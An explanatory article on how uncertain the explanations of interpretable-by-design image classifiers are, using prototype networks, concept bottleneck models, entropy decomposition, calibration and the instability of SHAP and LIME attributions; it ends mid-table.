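# Uncertainty about the explanations of interpretable-by-design models

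## How interpretable-by-design models explain a prediction

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model that computes each prediction from parts that people can understand, and those parts are its explanation. In image classification, the parts are usually stored examples that the image resembles, or named concepts, such as "red crown", that the model detects in the image. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate procedure, applied after training to a model that was not designed to explain its predictions.

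Classifiers normally attach a probability to the label they predict, but seldom a comparable measure to the reasons for it. Confidence in the label does not guarantee confidence in the reasons. A bird classifier's 99% probability for "woodpecker" may be justified even if training it again on the same photographs would have shifted most of the credit for the prediction from the bird's head to its wing. Uncertainty about the label is called predictive uncertainty, and uncertainty about the reasons for it is called explanatory uncertainty.

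Most work on uncertainty about the explanations of interpretable-by-design models concerns two designs, prototype networks and concept bottleneck models. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines both the same way, as models in which a small set of basis concepts, each with an influence score, feeds the final prediction step. For every input, the model therefore outputs both a label and an explanation. Researchers have tried both designs on the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species, so a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker can serve as the example for each.

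### The woodpecker in a prototype network

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. Its descendants have become the dominant interpretable models in computer vision, according to *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025). ProtoPNet has three components.

An encoder, which is an ordinary convolutional network, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes roughly one patch of the image.

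A prototype layer then compares the grid with stored prototypes, ten for each species and so 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a grid cell. The layer takes the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The model keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities, so each prototype gets a single score for how strongly its pattern appears somewhere in the picture. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a clay-colored sparrow's head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. If the logarithm is natural, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

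A final linear layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up into one score per species. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. At the start of training, the weight between a prototype and its own species is 1, and the weight between a prototype and any other species is −0.5. A later training stage adjusts these weights and pushes the negative ones toward zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a gull".

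For the woodpecker, the photographed bird's head has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical red-bellied woodpecker head, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a prototypical wing. If both similarities had their starting weight of 1, they would add 10.891 to the species score, and the other eight woodpecker prototypes would add their own amounts. The explanation is the list of prototypes with their similarities. A reader can look at each prototype because training replaces it with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species.

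*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives the usual grounds for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture ensures the first two but not the third, because the encoder that determines how close an image part is to a prototype is a deep network that nobody can read directly. The box that the software draws around the matching part of the photograph is also approximate. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) points out that a similarity score often depends on pixels outside that box.

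Using prototypes reduces accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues tested six encoders on cropped bird images and measured accuracies of 76.1% to 80.2% for ProtoPNet, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the same encoders without prototypes.

### The woodpecker in a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) explains the same photograph with words instead of pictures. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as

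ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the photograph, g predicts a list of named concepts from it, and f predicts the species from the concepts. The label predictor f receives nothing else, which is why the authors call the concept layer a bottleneck. For birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color and beak shape. Their g is a large image network that gives each concept a raw score, or logit, and a sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability that the concept is present. Their f is a single linear layer.

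The explanation then consists of the concept values and their weights in f. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They cover three of the 112 concepts, in a version of the model where f takes the logits as input.

| Concept | Logit from g | Probability | Weight for "red-bellied woodpecker" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Striped wing | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
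| Yellow belly | −1.4 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.7 |

Together, the three concepts add 4.4 to the woodpecker's score. A birder who sees that the wing is striped can overrule the model by raising that concept's logit to, say, 3.0, which raises the total to 7.0. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. In their experiments, interventions improved accuracy substantially, although on birds a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts.

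There are three ways to train the two halves. In the independent scheme, f learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential scheme, it learns from g's predictions, and in the joint scheme, f and g learn together under a combined loss. The error on bird species was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential and 19.9% with joint, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. The choice of scheme can also affect the explanation, because f fits its weights to different inputs in each one.

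According to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a single annotator marked each attribute of an image in the original bird data as present or absent and rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Koh and colleagues cut the 312 attributes to 112 and settled each one by majority vote within a species, so every red-bellied woodpecker has the same labels. This removed much of the noise, but also the annotators' uncertainty, from the concept labels used to train most later bird CBMs.

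### Single numbers

Both explanations are point estimates, single best values with no range around them. Vadillo, Santana and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* that once training has fixed a prototype network's prototypes, the network can give only one distance from the input to each of them. A reader can't tell from the figure 6.499 whether a retrained network would have produced 6.4 or 3.

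The concept bottleneck model is a less clear case. A probability of 0.60 for "striped wing" reflects uncertainty about whether the wing is striped. But the 0.60 comes from one fitted network, and another network trained on the same images might have given 0.85. The weight of 1.0 beside the 0.60 has no measure of uncertainty.

Post-hoc methods also tend to report numbers without a measure of their uncertainty. The best known produce feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one such method, LIME. To explain a prediction about an image, LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, grays out random selections of patches and records the model's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to those outputs, counting copies closer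 to the original more heavily, and reports the weights as the explanation.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time, crediting each with the change in the expected output. This credit depends on the order, so a feature's SHAP value is its average credit over all orders. The values add up exactly to the difference between the output for this input and the average output. Exact calculation takes a lot of computing time, so software usually approximates the values.

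Random sampling is one source of uncertainty in a LIME explanation, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) observed. ProtoPNet and the CBM explain predictions without random sampling, so the same trained model always gives the same explanation for the same photograph of a woodpecker. Any uncertainty in that explanation must come from the photograph, the training data, or the choice of one model among many.

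### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers already had names for these sources of uncertainty in predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the input or the data, such as a blurred photograph, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, as when a species has only a handful of training photographs, and more data could reduce it.

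The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and it is one bit when two labels have half each. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the decomposition as

H[p(y | x, D)] = E_w[ H[p(y | x, w)] ] + I(y; w | x, D)

where y is the label, x the input, D the training data and w the parameters of the model. The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, with the average running over all parameter settings that the data leave plausible. The first term on the right is the expected entropy of the individual predictions. It is the doubt that would remain if someone revealed the correct parameters, and so it stands for aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between prediction and parameters,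 which is how much one would learn about the label by learning the parameters. It stands for epistemic uncertainty.

In practice the average usually runs over an ensemble, a handful of networks trained separately. Suppose two networks each give a probability that a bird is a red-bellied woodpecker and not a second, similar species:

| Photograph | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
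|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.00 bits |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| C | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 bit | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits |

The averaged prediction is 50% in every row. For photograph A, each network's prediction is near 50%, which marks the picture as ambiguous. For B, each network's prediction is near 0% or 100% and the networks contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. A single network cannot show this difference, because the mutual information is always zero when there is only one setting of the parameters.

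For photograph C, the networks favor different species, yet the measured epistemic uncertainty is low because each network spreads its probability widely. Gillis and Trappenberg list this weakness among the known criticisms of the decomposition. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) examines whether the two terms are appropriate measures at all.

The aleatoric and epistemic terms also interfere with each other. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trained ensembles of image classifiers of increasing size and held out three classes of images as unfamiliar. The aleatoric term often identified the unfamiliar images better than the epistemic term, which should be the better signal for them. As the networks grew, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%,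 partly because a finite ensemble can only produce results in which the aleatoric term is larger when total uncertainty is very low. Bigger ensembles reduce the problem but require more computation.

Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a modeling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side of it depending on the model class and the features. For example, if a bird's wing is hidden, the species may be irreducibly ambiguous to a model that receives one photograph. The ambiguity may disappear if the model also receives a recording of the bird's call.

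### Calibration

A stated probability can be wrong as a probability even when the label is right. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it for a predicted label Ŷ with confidence P̂ as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

so that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Suppose a bird classifier labels 200 photographs, 100 of them with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6, and gets 75 of the first hundred and 60 of the second hundred right. At 0.6 it is calibrated. At 0.9 it is overconfident by 0.15. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages these gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each group and here comes to 0.075.

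Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were more confident than accurate, whereas a small network of an older design was not. A correction with a single parameter, fitted on held-out data, removed much of this overconfidence. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) compared correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and still describe modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated. They also warn that the expected calibration error is sensitive to design choices, so a low value is weaker evidence of good calibration than it looks. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless. If all 200 species were equally common, a classifier could achieve perfect calibration by giving each species a probability of 0.5% for every photograph.

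Researchers first developed these ideas for predictions and later applied them to explanations. In 2024, Vadillo and colleagues applied the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to prototype explanations, though with new measures based on distances to probabilistic prototypes. The same year, Qian and colleagues applied conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to build sets that contain the true answer at a chosen rate. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty for individual concepts. These ideas are easiest to apply when an explanation contains something a person can check, such as whether the wing is striped. They are harder to apply to a similarity score of 6.499, because there is no recorded correct value to compare it with.

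## What an explanation can be uncertain about

A person can doubt five different things about a model's explanation. Each doubt takes different evidence to resolve, so a single score for "explanation uncertainty" means little unless it is clear which doubt it measures.

| What is uncertain | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The numerical estimate | Would running the explanation procedure again on the same model and photograph give a different number? | A SHAP value computed from a random sample |
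| The presence of a concept | Would a closer look at this bird settle the matter? | A branch hides the wing, which may or may not be striped |
| The model's parts | Would more training photographs be likely to change the weights, concepts or prototypes? | With few photographs of the species, the weight on "striped wing" could be 0.5 or 2 |
| The choice of model | Could someone swap in an equally accurate model with different reasons? | One accurate model relies on the crown and another on the wing |
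| The meaning of a part | Does the part respond to what its label names? | The score for "red crown" rises for any red patch near the head |

The table groups uncertainties by what they concern, while the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" group them by cause. Both causes can affect the same item. The concept bottleneck model's 0.60 for "striped wing" could reflect a hidden wing (aleatoric) or too few training examples (epistemic).

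Numerical estimates are uncertain when a procedure approximates an explanation instead of calculating it exactly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run, on the same trained classifier and the same application, ranks savings, checking account status and credit history highest, and an applicant who sees only one list can't tell that the other exists. SHAP treats a feature as absent by filling it in with values from background data, and each run draws a new sample of 100 background records.

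Uncertainty about the model's parts would remain even if every number were exact. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits. People write each digit in several ways, so several sets of prototypes may represent the digits about equally well, but a network stores only one of these sets.

More data usually narrows the range of plausible parts, but it may still leave a choice between models. If every bird with a red crown also has a striped wing, more photographs of such birds won't distinguish a model that uses the crown from one that uses the wing. The candidate models form a Rashomon set, the set of models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's loss. Unlike a probability distribution over the model's parts, a Rashomon set doesn't assign each possibility a weight.

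The meaning of an explanation can be uncertain even when the number, the photograph and the model are not in dispute. A part of the model labeled "red crown" may respond to something else, or it may carry information about the species beyond the color of the crown, a problem known as leakage.

### The argument from faithfulness by design

Supporters of interpretable-by-design models could object that their explanations have nothing to be uncertain about. The argument goes as follows:

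1. An explanation of a prediction is an account of how the model computed it.
2. A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the computation.
3. The explanation from an interpretable-by-design model consists of the very quantities that the model used.
4. Anyone who has the model can read those quantities exactly.
5. Therefore nothing about the explanation is uncertain.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the strongest case for the premises, though she doesn't draw this conclusion about uncertainty. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she uses "explanation" to mean an understanding of how a model works, not how the world works. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does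 not know which cases those are.

An explanation can match all of a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race. In that case, the linear model could reproduce the scores by using race even though COMPAS does not.

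Rudin's alternative is a rule list learned from Florida court data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. If the list predicts an arrest for a 40-year-old with five prior offenses, the reason is the rule that produced the prediction, "more than three prior offenses". Rudin makes the same claim for ProtoPNet, describing its weighted similarities as "the actual computations of the model".

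A formula from statistics shows how much of the uncertainty this removes. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to the credit R that an explanation assigns to one feature:

Var(R) = Var_θ( E[R | θ] ) + E_θ[ Var(R | θ) ]

Here θ is the parameters of a model drawn from the set of plausible models. The first term on the right is the variation between models, and the second is the average variation between repeated explanations of the same model. If the explanation is the model's own deterministic computation, the second term is zero and the first is unchanged.

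The argument therefore rules out uncertainty about the numerical estimate, except in models that make random draws when they predict, as Vadillo and colleagues' network does. How much this reduces disagreement between explanations depends on the data. Hwang and colleagues compared how SHAP explanations differed across retrained models and across repeated runs on one model. An exact explanation would have removed only the differences between runs. These were generally smaller than the differences between models on two datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, but larger on two with about 45,000.

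The other four uncertainties remain, and Rudin's paper contains examples of them. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, many of them from a survey. Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the surveys will contain an error. With exactly 130 independent entries, the figure would be 73%. Rudin uses this to argue for simpler models, and a rule list with three inputs would be affected only about 3% of the time. But in those cases the explanation would match the list's calculation and still be false of the person, such as "more than three prior offenses" for somebody who has one. Uncertainty about presence therefore passes unchanged into the explanation, even when the calculation is transparent.

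Rudin explicitly discusses uncertainty about a model's parts and about which model to choose. Small changes in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree, and correlated features can give linear models with very different weights and exactly the same performance. Rudin suspects that the cause is often a large Rashomon set, meaning many models with similar accuracy, and counts it as an advantage because an expert can pick the most sensible model without losing accuracy. This choice is welcome when building a model, but it also means that a defendant might have received a different explanation from another equally accurate model.

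The meaning of an explanation can be uncertain. In a figure caption about what ProtoPNet compares in a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, Rudin writes that one prototype "seems to consider the abdomen and leg". The similarity score is exact, but a person guessed what it measures by looking at a heatmap.

A defender of the argument has a good reply to doubts about the model's parts and the choice of model. An explanation concerns the model that made the prediction, so what other models would have done is irrelevant. According to *Statistics and explainability* (2024), some researchers agree that explanations should cover only the model, while others want them to cover the process that generated the data as well. Which view is right seems to depend on how the explanation will be used. A lawyer who asks why a court's software flagged a client needs to know what the software computed. A birder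 who wants to learn which markings identify a woodpecker is using the model as evidence about woodpeckers, and should want to know whether the same photographs would have supported a different conclusion. The reply doesn't resolve doubts about presence and meaning for either use, because both concern a part of the deployed model and whether its label is true.

The remaining uncertainty is also easier to study when explanations are faithful by design. In *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) criticize common definitions of explanation uncertainty for mixing variation from the model with variation added by the explainer. In their view, separating the two appears to require definitions based on interpretable-by-design models, although these models still lack reliable measures of uncertainty.

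### A certain prediction with an uncertain reason

Suppose a model uses two concepts, red crown (c₁) and striped wing (c₂), and computes

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

A sigmoid function turns the score into the probability of "red-bellied woodpecker". Both concepts are clearly present, so c₁ = c₂ = 1. The training data leave two settings of the weights (w₁, w₂) equally plausible, (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each has half of the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the data.

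Both settings give a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95, but they give different reasons for the prediction, and the two reasons are equally likely. With the weights (3, 0), the model classifies the bird as a woodpecker because of its crown, and with (0, 3), because of its wing. The mutual information between the label and the weights is zero, so the prediction shows no epistemic uncertainty. A better measure of predictive uncertainty would not reveal the uncertainty about the reason, because both settings give the same output for this photograph.

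Averaging the explanations makes the problem worse. The average weights are (1.5, 1.5), which suggests that the crown and the wing matter equally, but they don't in either of the plausible models.

The models disagree about another bird, one with a red crown and a plain wing. Its probability is 0.95 under (3, 0) and 0.50 under (0, 3), and the mutual information rises to 0.21 bits. The same thing happens if a birder corrects "striped wing" to "absent" on the original photograph, because the correction lowers only the (0, 3) model's prediction. Uncertainty about the reason for a prediction therefore matters as soon as someone acts on that reason.

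The reverse is just as easy to construct. Suppose a model has a single concept, which is present, and its weight is either 0.2 or 4 with equal probability. The reason is the same every time, because there is only one concept and it always counts in favor of the species, but the predicted probability of the species is either 0.55 or 0.98.

| Model | Plausible weights | Probability of the label | Uncertainty about which concept is the reason | Mutual information between label and weights |
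|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | (3, 0) or (0, 3) | 0.95 or 0.95 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| One concept | 0.2 or 4 | 0.55 or 0.98 | 0 bits | 0.22 bits |

The one-concept reason is fixed only in which concept it names. If the explanation also reports how much that concept contributed, the amount is very uncertain. A measure of explanatory uncertainty therefore has to be defined for a specific claim, such as "the crown contributed most" or "the crown contributed 3 points".

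Confident predictions can also have unstable explanations in practice. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP repeatedly on predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, and on predictions between 0.4 and 0.6. The explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on a credit dataset with 45,000 records, the explanations of the confident predictions varied more for several types of model. The trained model was the same in every run, so the uncertainty is in the numerical estimate, unlike in the two-weight example. In both cases, though, a user who trusted the explanation because the prediction was confident would have been misled.

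This is a problem for methods that use predictive uncertainty to screen explanations. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rejecting an explanation as unreliable when the prediction's epistemic uncertainty is high. High uncertainty is a sensible warning sign, because a model may produce poor explanations as well as poor predictions on unfamiliar inputs. But low uncertainty does not show that an explanation is reliable, since the two-weight model would pass this screen with the best possible score.

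### Explaining uncertainty and being uncertain about an explanation

*ConformaDecompose* (Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) divides research on uncertainty in explainable AI into work that uses uncertainty to explain how a model behaves and work that assesses the uncertainty of explanations. Its own method is of the first kind. It starts from a prediction interval, such as a range for a car's resale value, whose width depends on the model's errors on a held-out set of cars. The method then gradually gives less weight to held-out cars unlike the one being priced and records how far the interval shrinks. If the width falls from $4,000 to $2,500, dissimilar cars accounted for $1,500 of it. The result explains why the prediction is uncertain, but does not assess how reliable that explanation is.

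A related technique, uncertainty attribution, divides the uncertainty of a prediction among the input features. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) trained two ensembles to classify faces. The first was trained only on pictures without eyeglasses, and the second received additional training on pictures with them. When the first ensemble was uncertain about a face with glasses, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses. That share fell after the additional training. A developer could use such a result to decide which pictures to collect.

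Bley and colleagues' method takes an ordinary explanation from each network in the ensemble and computes how the explanations vary together. If eᵢ is the credit that a network's explanation gives to feature i, and the credits add up to the network's output, then the variance of the output across the ensemble is

s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

This follows from the standard rule for the variance of a sum. The right side sums all the entries of a matrix. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one feature's credit, and each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of two features' credits. The variance of a credit is also an obvious measure of uncertainty about the explanation, so this matrix connects the two research programs.

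In the two-weight example, each concept's credit is 3 in half of the cases and 0 in the other half:

| | Red crown | Striped wing |
|---|---|---|
| Red crown | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| Striped wing | −2.25 | 2.25 |

The four entries correctly add up to zero, because the score never varies. The diagonal entries alone add up to 4.5. They are informative about uncertainty in the reasons, since the credit for each concept does vary, but it would be wrong to use them to explain uncertainty in the prediction, which has none. Adding up each row, including the off-diagonal entries, gives zero for both concepts. This is correct for the prediction but doesn't show that the coin flip changes the credit for each concept.

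Bley and colleagues tested both summaries on seven regression datasets by removing features in order of their attributed uncertainty and measuring how quickly the variance of the ensemble's predictions fell. On average the diagonal did slightly better than the row sums, and they suggest that joint effects are hard to assign to single features. But they tested only the 100 most uncertain predictions in each dataset, which were unlikely to include cases like the two-weight example, where the reasons vary but the prediction stays the same.

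*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which the variance of attributions can serve both purposes. Predictive uncertainty must be measured as the variance across an ensemble. The attribution method must be linear in the prediction, so that the attribution of a sum of outputs is the sum of their attributions. Its attributions must also add up to the prediction. Methods that trace the output back through the network without random sampling can meet these conditions. LIME and sampling-based versions of SHAP do not, because their own random variation adds to the variance.

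Schiller and colleagues then compared attribution methods on eight metrics, using images of handwritten digits and a wine-quality dataset with 11 features. They created their ensembles by randomly switching off parts of a single network. On the wine data, they repeated each uncertainty attribution with new random seeds and compared the feature rankings. The rank correlation was 0.96 to 0.98 for the three methods that meet the conditions and 0.01 to 0.13 for SHAP and LIME. They also moved one feature at a time far outside its usual range, which should raise its share of the uncertainty. The feature's rank improved under those three methods and got worse under SHAP and LIME.

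In a test of whether similar inputs receive similar attributions, SHAP scored best on the wine data despite its random variation. On the digits, altering patches of the image lowered the patches' rank under every method, which may mean that the attributions were poor or that the test does not suit images. Two metrics for whether added uncertainty reaches the right features were almost uncorrelated. The paper concludes that no single metric is enough and presents the experiments as an illustration of its framework.

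The stated conditions ensure that the whole matrix adds up to the predictive variance, but not that the diagonal does, and Schiller and colleagues define an uncertainty attribution as the diagonal alone. The two-weight model satisfies every condition, yet its diagonal gives 4.5 units of variance for a prediction that has none. None of the eight metrics tests whether the size of a variance correctly reflects uncertainty about the reasons for a prediction. An attribution can be perfectly repeatable and still understate how much the reasons would change under another plausible model.

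A concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer meets the conditions without any extra procedure, because its contributions, plus any constant term, add up to the species score. An ensemble of such models could therefore provide both kinds of information from one matrix. However, the variance of a contribution does not separate uncertainty about whether a concept is present from uncertainty about its weight. Suppose one network gives "red crown" a logit of 2.2 and a weight of 1.5, and another gives it a logit of 3.3 and a weight of 1.0. The contribution is 3.3 in both, so its variance is zero, even though the networks assign different probabilities and weights to a red crown.

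## What unstable feature attributions show

Much of the research on unreliable explanations concerns feature attributions. It usually measures instability, which is how much the attribution scores change when something else does. Researchers have tested this by changing the input slightly, rerunning the explainer on the same model and input, or retraining the model. Whether instability shows that an explanation is wrong, or stability shows that it is right, depends on what changed.

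### Small changes to the input

Early criticism focused on the input. Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou published *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* in 2019. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, credit them with pointing out that attributions are highly sensitive to the explainer's settings and to adversarial changes, which are small edits designed to do as much damage as possible. A year earlier, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola had proposed a measure of this sensitivity, the local Lipschitz estimate. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, use it in this form:

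L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x. The measure is the largest difference between the explanation for x and the explanation for any nearby input, relative to the distance between the two inputs. A low value means the explanation is stable.

A high value does not show that the explanation is wrong. One of Slack and colleagues' own test functions makes this clear. It has a different linear formula in each quarter of the plane, and two of the four are:

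f(x, y) = 0.3x + 0.2y, when x > 0 and y > 0

f(x, y) = −0.8x + 0.2y, when x ≤ 0 and y > 0

The points (0.01, 1) and (−0.01, 1) are 0.02 apart, and their outputs are almost the same, 0.203 and 0.208. But the correct coefficient of x is 0.3 at one point and −0.8 at the other. A perfect explainer would therefore have a Lipschitz value of at least 55 (1.1 divided by 0.02). An explainer that gave the same coefficients everywhere would have a value of zero but would be wrong in at least three of the four quarters.

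For explainers that use random sampling, the measure also includes sampling noise. If two runs of LIME typically differ by 0.05 on identical inputs, and the measure compares inputs 0.01 apart, noise alone can contribute 5 (0.05/0.01) to the result. Measuring how much of the instability comes from sampling requires rerunning the explainer on the same input.

### Repeated runs on one model

Slack and colleagues developed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, to measure this sampling uncertainty from a single run. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that estimates the attributions with a weighted regression.

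1. As in LIME, the explainer collects the model's output y for each of N altered copies of the input, called perturbations. Each copy z is a list of ones and zeros that records which features are present.
2. Each copy gets a weight π(z). BayesLIME weights copies by closeness, as LIME does, and BayesSHAP uses the weights that turn the regression coefficients into SHAP values.
3. The explainer assumes that the output is a linear function of the features plus an error, y = φᵀz + ε. The error has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²/π(z), so the line has to fit the heavily weighted copies more closely.
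4. The coefficients φ start with a normal prior centered on zero, and σ² has a prior with very little influence. Combining these with the N outputs gives a posterior distribution for the coefficients:

φ | σ², Z, Y ~ Normal(φ̂, Vσ²), with V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠY

5. The explainer draws repeatedly from this posterior and reports, for each feature, a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability under these assumptions.

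Z holds the altered copies, Y the outputs, Π the weights, and I is the identity matrix. The center of the posterior, φ̂, equals the estimate that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would produce from the same copies and weights, so the Bayesian version adds an interval without changing the estimate.

The interval also helps with a practical problem, because neither LIME nor KernelSHAP offers guidance on how many perturbations to use. Slack and colleagues start with a small number S, measure the average weighted squared error s² and the average weight π̄, and then calculate how many more perturbations a 95% interval needs to reach a margin of m on either side of the estimate:

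G = 4s² / (π̄ × (m / 1.96)²) − S

With S = 200, s² = 0.05, π̄ = 0.5 and m = 0.05, about 415 more perturbations are needed. Halving the margin to 0.025 raises that to about 2,260, because the total grows with the inverse square of the margin. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000 at the stricter settings, so a fixed number of perturbations would be too large for some images and too small for others.

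Slack and colleagues checked the intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and counting how often they contained the true attribution. This share, called the coverage, should be 95%.

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Photographs of broccoli | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| Photographs of scuba divers | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Handwritten digit 1 | 95.8% | 98.4% |
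| Handwritten digit 4 | 97.2% | 90.1% |

BayesLIME is close to the target, while BayesSHAP is overconfident on several datasets. The results also depend on the weak prior. With stronger priors for σ² on the digit 4, coverage ranged from 72.2% to 100%.

The "true" attributions in this test came from the same method with 10,000 perturbations. The test therefore measures how well a small sample predicts the result of a large one, not whether a linear function describes the model.

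Suppose a bird classifier outputs 1 when both the crown and the wing are visible and 0 otherwise, and all copies have equal weight. If each part is visible in a random half of the copies, the best-fitting coefficient in the formula above is ⅓ for each part. The 95% intervals run from about 0.24 to 0.43 with 100 copies and from 0.32 to 0.34 with 10,000. Yet when both parts are visible, hiding either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. More sampling therefore narrows the intervals around a number that badly understates both effects. The coverage test would not reveal the problem, since about 90% of the 100-copy intervals would contain the 10,000-copy answer.

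Slack and colleagues prove in general that as the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients goes to zero, but the error term ε converges to the bias of the linear approximation. BayesLIME reports this error separately, so a careful user could notice the poor fit. In the crown-and-wing example, the average squared error stays at about 0.083 however many copies the explainer uses.

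Some evidence suggests that the error term is useful. Slack and colleagues chose explanations for 15 digit images, using the error term to select those from BayesLIME and the usual measure of fit to select those from LIME. They then hid the features that each explanation ranked highest and asked 31 people to identify the digits. The participants misidentified 30.7% of the images masked using BayesLIME and 25.7% of those masked using LIME, which suggests that BayesLIME had found slightly more informative regions.

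It is less clear that the Bayesian methods make explanations more stable. Slack and colleagues report an average improvement of 53% on the Lipschitz measure. Since the estimate is the same as LIME's for the same perturbations, the gain presumably comes from their sampling method, which picks the perturbations whose outputs the linear fit is least certain about. Madaan and colleagues ran four explainers repeatedly and measured how much the feature rankings disagreed, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for no agreement:

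| Explainer | Diabetes data, 8 features | Synthetic data, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.160 | 0.569 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.058 | 0.991 |
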